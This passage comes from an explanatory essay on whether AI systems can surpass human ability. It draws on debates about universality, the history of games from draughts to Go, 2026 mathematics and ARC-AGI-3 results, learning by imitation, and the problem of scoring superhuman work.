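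LeCun and Hassabis hardly disagree on that question. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. His view of human intelligence even supports the returns premise, because if evolution fitted people to the tasks that helped them survive, we have no reason to expect them to be near the best possible at chess, calculus or designing medicines.

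Goldfeder and colleagues do challenge one part of the conclusion, that a single system could be best at nearly everything. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist. But they accept that a broad system could pass each task to a specialised part of itself. A large enough collection of specialists, with a way to choose the right one for each task, would still meet the definition of superintelligence.

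The physicist David Deutsch starts from universality, as Hassabis does, but uses it to argue for a kind of ceiling. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people can understand anything that can be explained. Walsh notes that a dog would not play chess however fast it thought. Deutsch would say that people, unlike dogs, have already crossed the threshold of universality, so no mind could be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. Another mind could only be faster or have more memory, and people can increase both with computers.

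Universality in this sense allows for enormous differences in ability. A computer from the 1950s, given enough tape, could run any program that runs today, but it might take centuries to finish. If a machine worked out a new theory in one day and a person needed a million times as long, the person would take about 2,700 years. A difference in speed alone could therefore keep a person from producing the theory in time for it to be useful.

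Deutsch's claim is also hard to test. If a proof were ten million pages long and had no shorter version, a mathematician might check every line she had time to read and still not understand why the theorem was true. Either the proof explains something she cannot understand, or it does not count as an explanation. If Deutsch is right, people could follow anything a superintelligence discovered, given enough time and help, though they might never have discovered it themselves.

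### How machines passed people at games

Games provide the longest record of machines progressing from the level of a human novice to that of a champion. The early dates below are approximate because the first programs played few people.

| Game | Novice level | Champion level | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Mid-1950s | 1994 | Programs reached perfect play in 2007 |
| Chess | Late 1950s | 1997 | Ratings rose above 3,600, compared with 2,882 for the best human |
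| Go | About 1968 | 2016 | A new version beat the 2016 program 100 games to 0 in 2017 |

Programs took roughly 40 to 50 years to get from novice to champion in each game. If the gap is measured in years of research, this counts against Muehlhauser's picture of human differences as tiny. But programs kept improving after they reached champion level. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which started in 2017 with random moves and learned only by playing itself, overtook the 2016 version after 36 hours of training. It crossed the whole human range in that time, using a method that drew on decades of research.

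Chess ratings show roughly how far programs have surpassed people. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. If d is 700, that is about 1.7 points from 100 games. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the record for the highest human rating, might therefore draw three or four of 100 games against a top program and lose the rest. The comparison is inexact because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.

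Ability can also level off close to the best human, as it does in draughts. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that even a perfect player can only draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost only about seven games between 1950 and 1995. This left very little room to improve on his play, much less than there turned out to be above Carlsen in chess.

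The difference probably comes from the size of the games. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions and chess has more than 10⁴⁰, so a human expert sees a much smaller share of what matters in chess. Most scientific or commercial problems are more complicated than either game, which suggests that people perform far below the best possible level on them. But greater skill does not always improve results on a complex problem, as long-range weather forecasting shows.

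Games also illustrate Thorstad's point about computing. In 2022 Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, and found that steady improvement required exponentially more computing power. Programs still passed the best players at chess and Go, because computing power grew exponentially for decades.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar worlds

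Recent AI systems have crossed the human range much faster on some tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, but these changes cannot explain most of the rise.

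These problems are far beyond a typical adult and probably beyond most mathematicians in other specialities. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams, which included mathematicians, a few hours to work on 23 other FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19%, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Experts would have done much better with weeks, but it seems very unlikely that any one person could solve nearly all the Tier 4 problems.

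ARC-AGI-3 measures something that people find easier. It puts a player into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these worlds. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

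The lower figure is the fairer comparison with earlier models. The gap between the two figures suggests that much of the remaining weakness was in keeping track of information rather than in working out the rules. The test can show only that machines have caught up with people, because no score can exceed 100%.

Unsolved problems do not have this drawback, since a solution goes beyond what any person has managed. Genewein and colleagues list several that AI systems solved in 2026. One result is a proof that the equations for a moving fluid can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. An AI system wrote the second proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

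Genewein and colleagues describe some of these results only as candidates, including the claimed refutations of a well-known conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. OpenAI has also released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and warned that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). But even a few correct proofs of problems that specialists had failed to solve would show that machines do not have to stop at the level of the best human mathematicians.

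### Learning from human work

Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, and this might hold them near the human level. A system that perfectly predicted the moves of mediocre chess players would play mediocre chess. But a model trained by imitation can do somewhat better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than the move any one of them makes.

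Averaging can remove scattered mistakes, but it cannot supply an idea that none of the players had. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar worry about science, which they call the abstraction barrier. A model trained on human concepts may be able to recombine them but not form new ones from raw data. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or electromagnetism.

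That test is harder than anything a person has passed. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries, many scientists and a long series of experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model could take one step, such as finding the law of gravity from the recorded positions of the planets. The mathematical results of 2026 are relevant but do not settle the question, because a system can prove a new theorem using existing concepts.

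Developers also rely less on human examples than they used to. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often include practice on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing as the original training on text, or more. In such practice, a system can try many solutions and learn from the ones that work, as AlphaGo Zero did. It can learn from solutions that no person has found, as long as a computer can check whether they are right.

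### Work that is hard to mark

AI abilities are very uneven. GPT-6 Astra does better on research-level mathematics than on the ordinary computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level system to already be superhuman at many tasks, because the abilities that are hardest to build into machines will reach the human level last. In work that combines many skills, the parts that people still had to do would limit the overall speed, as clinical trials do in drug development.

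Uneven ability also makes test scores misleading. IQ tests are informative about people because those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which need not be true of machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes simple programs, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that scored about as well as people on IQ tests. Those programs could not do most of the other things that people with similar scores can do. Likewise, a machine's high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence that it can run a laboratory.

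A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train a system on mathematics and programming problems harder than any they could solve. Most other work cannot be checked this way, and developers often rely on people to say which of several answers is best. Suppose Farid trains a system to advise on foreign policy by repeatedly choosing the better of two plans it proposes. Once its plans improve beyond his ability to reliably tell which is better, he may start rewarding the more persuasive one. The system's ability could then level off near Farid's, even if it had the computing power to go much further.

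Running more copies of the system would not solve this problem. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of finding a brilliant plan, a thousand copies will almost certainly find at least one. But someone or something still has to pick it out from about 990 worse ones. In mathematics, a proof checker can do that in minutes.

Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a good way to score superhuman work the evaluation problem and count it among the main obstacles to superintelligence. Real-world results, such as whether a treaty holds or a patient recovers, can take the place of a human judge. But they arrive slowly and are affected by luck, so a system that learned from them would need many cases and perhaps many years. If machines level off near the human level anywhere, it will most likely be in work that is hard to score and whose results are this slow and uncertain.
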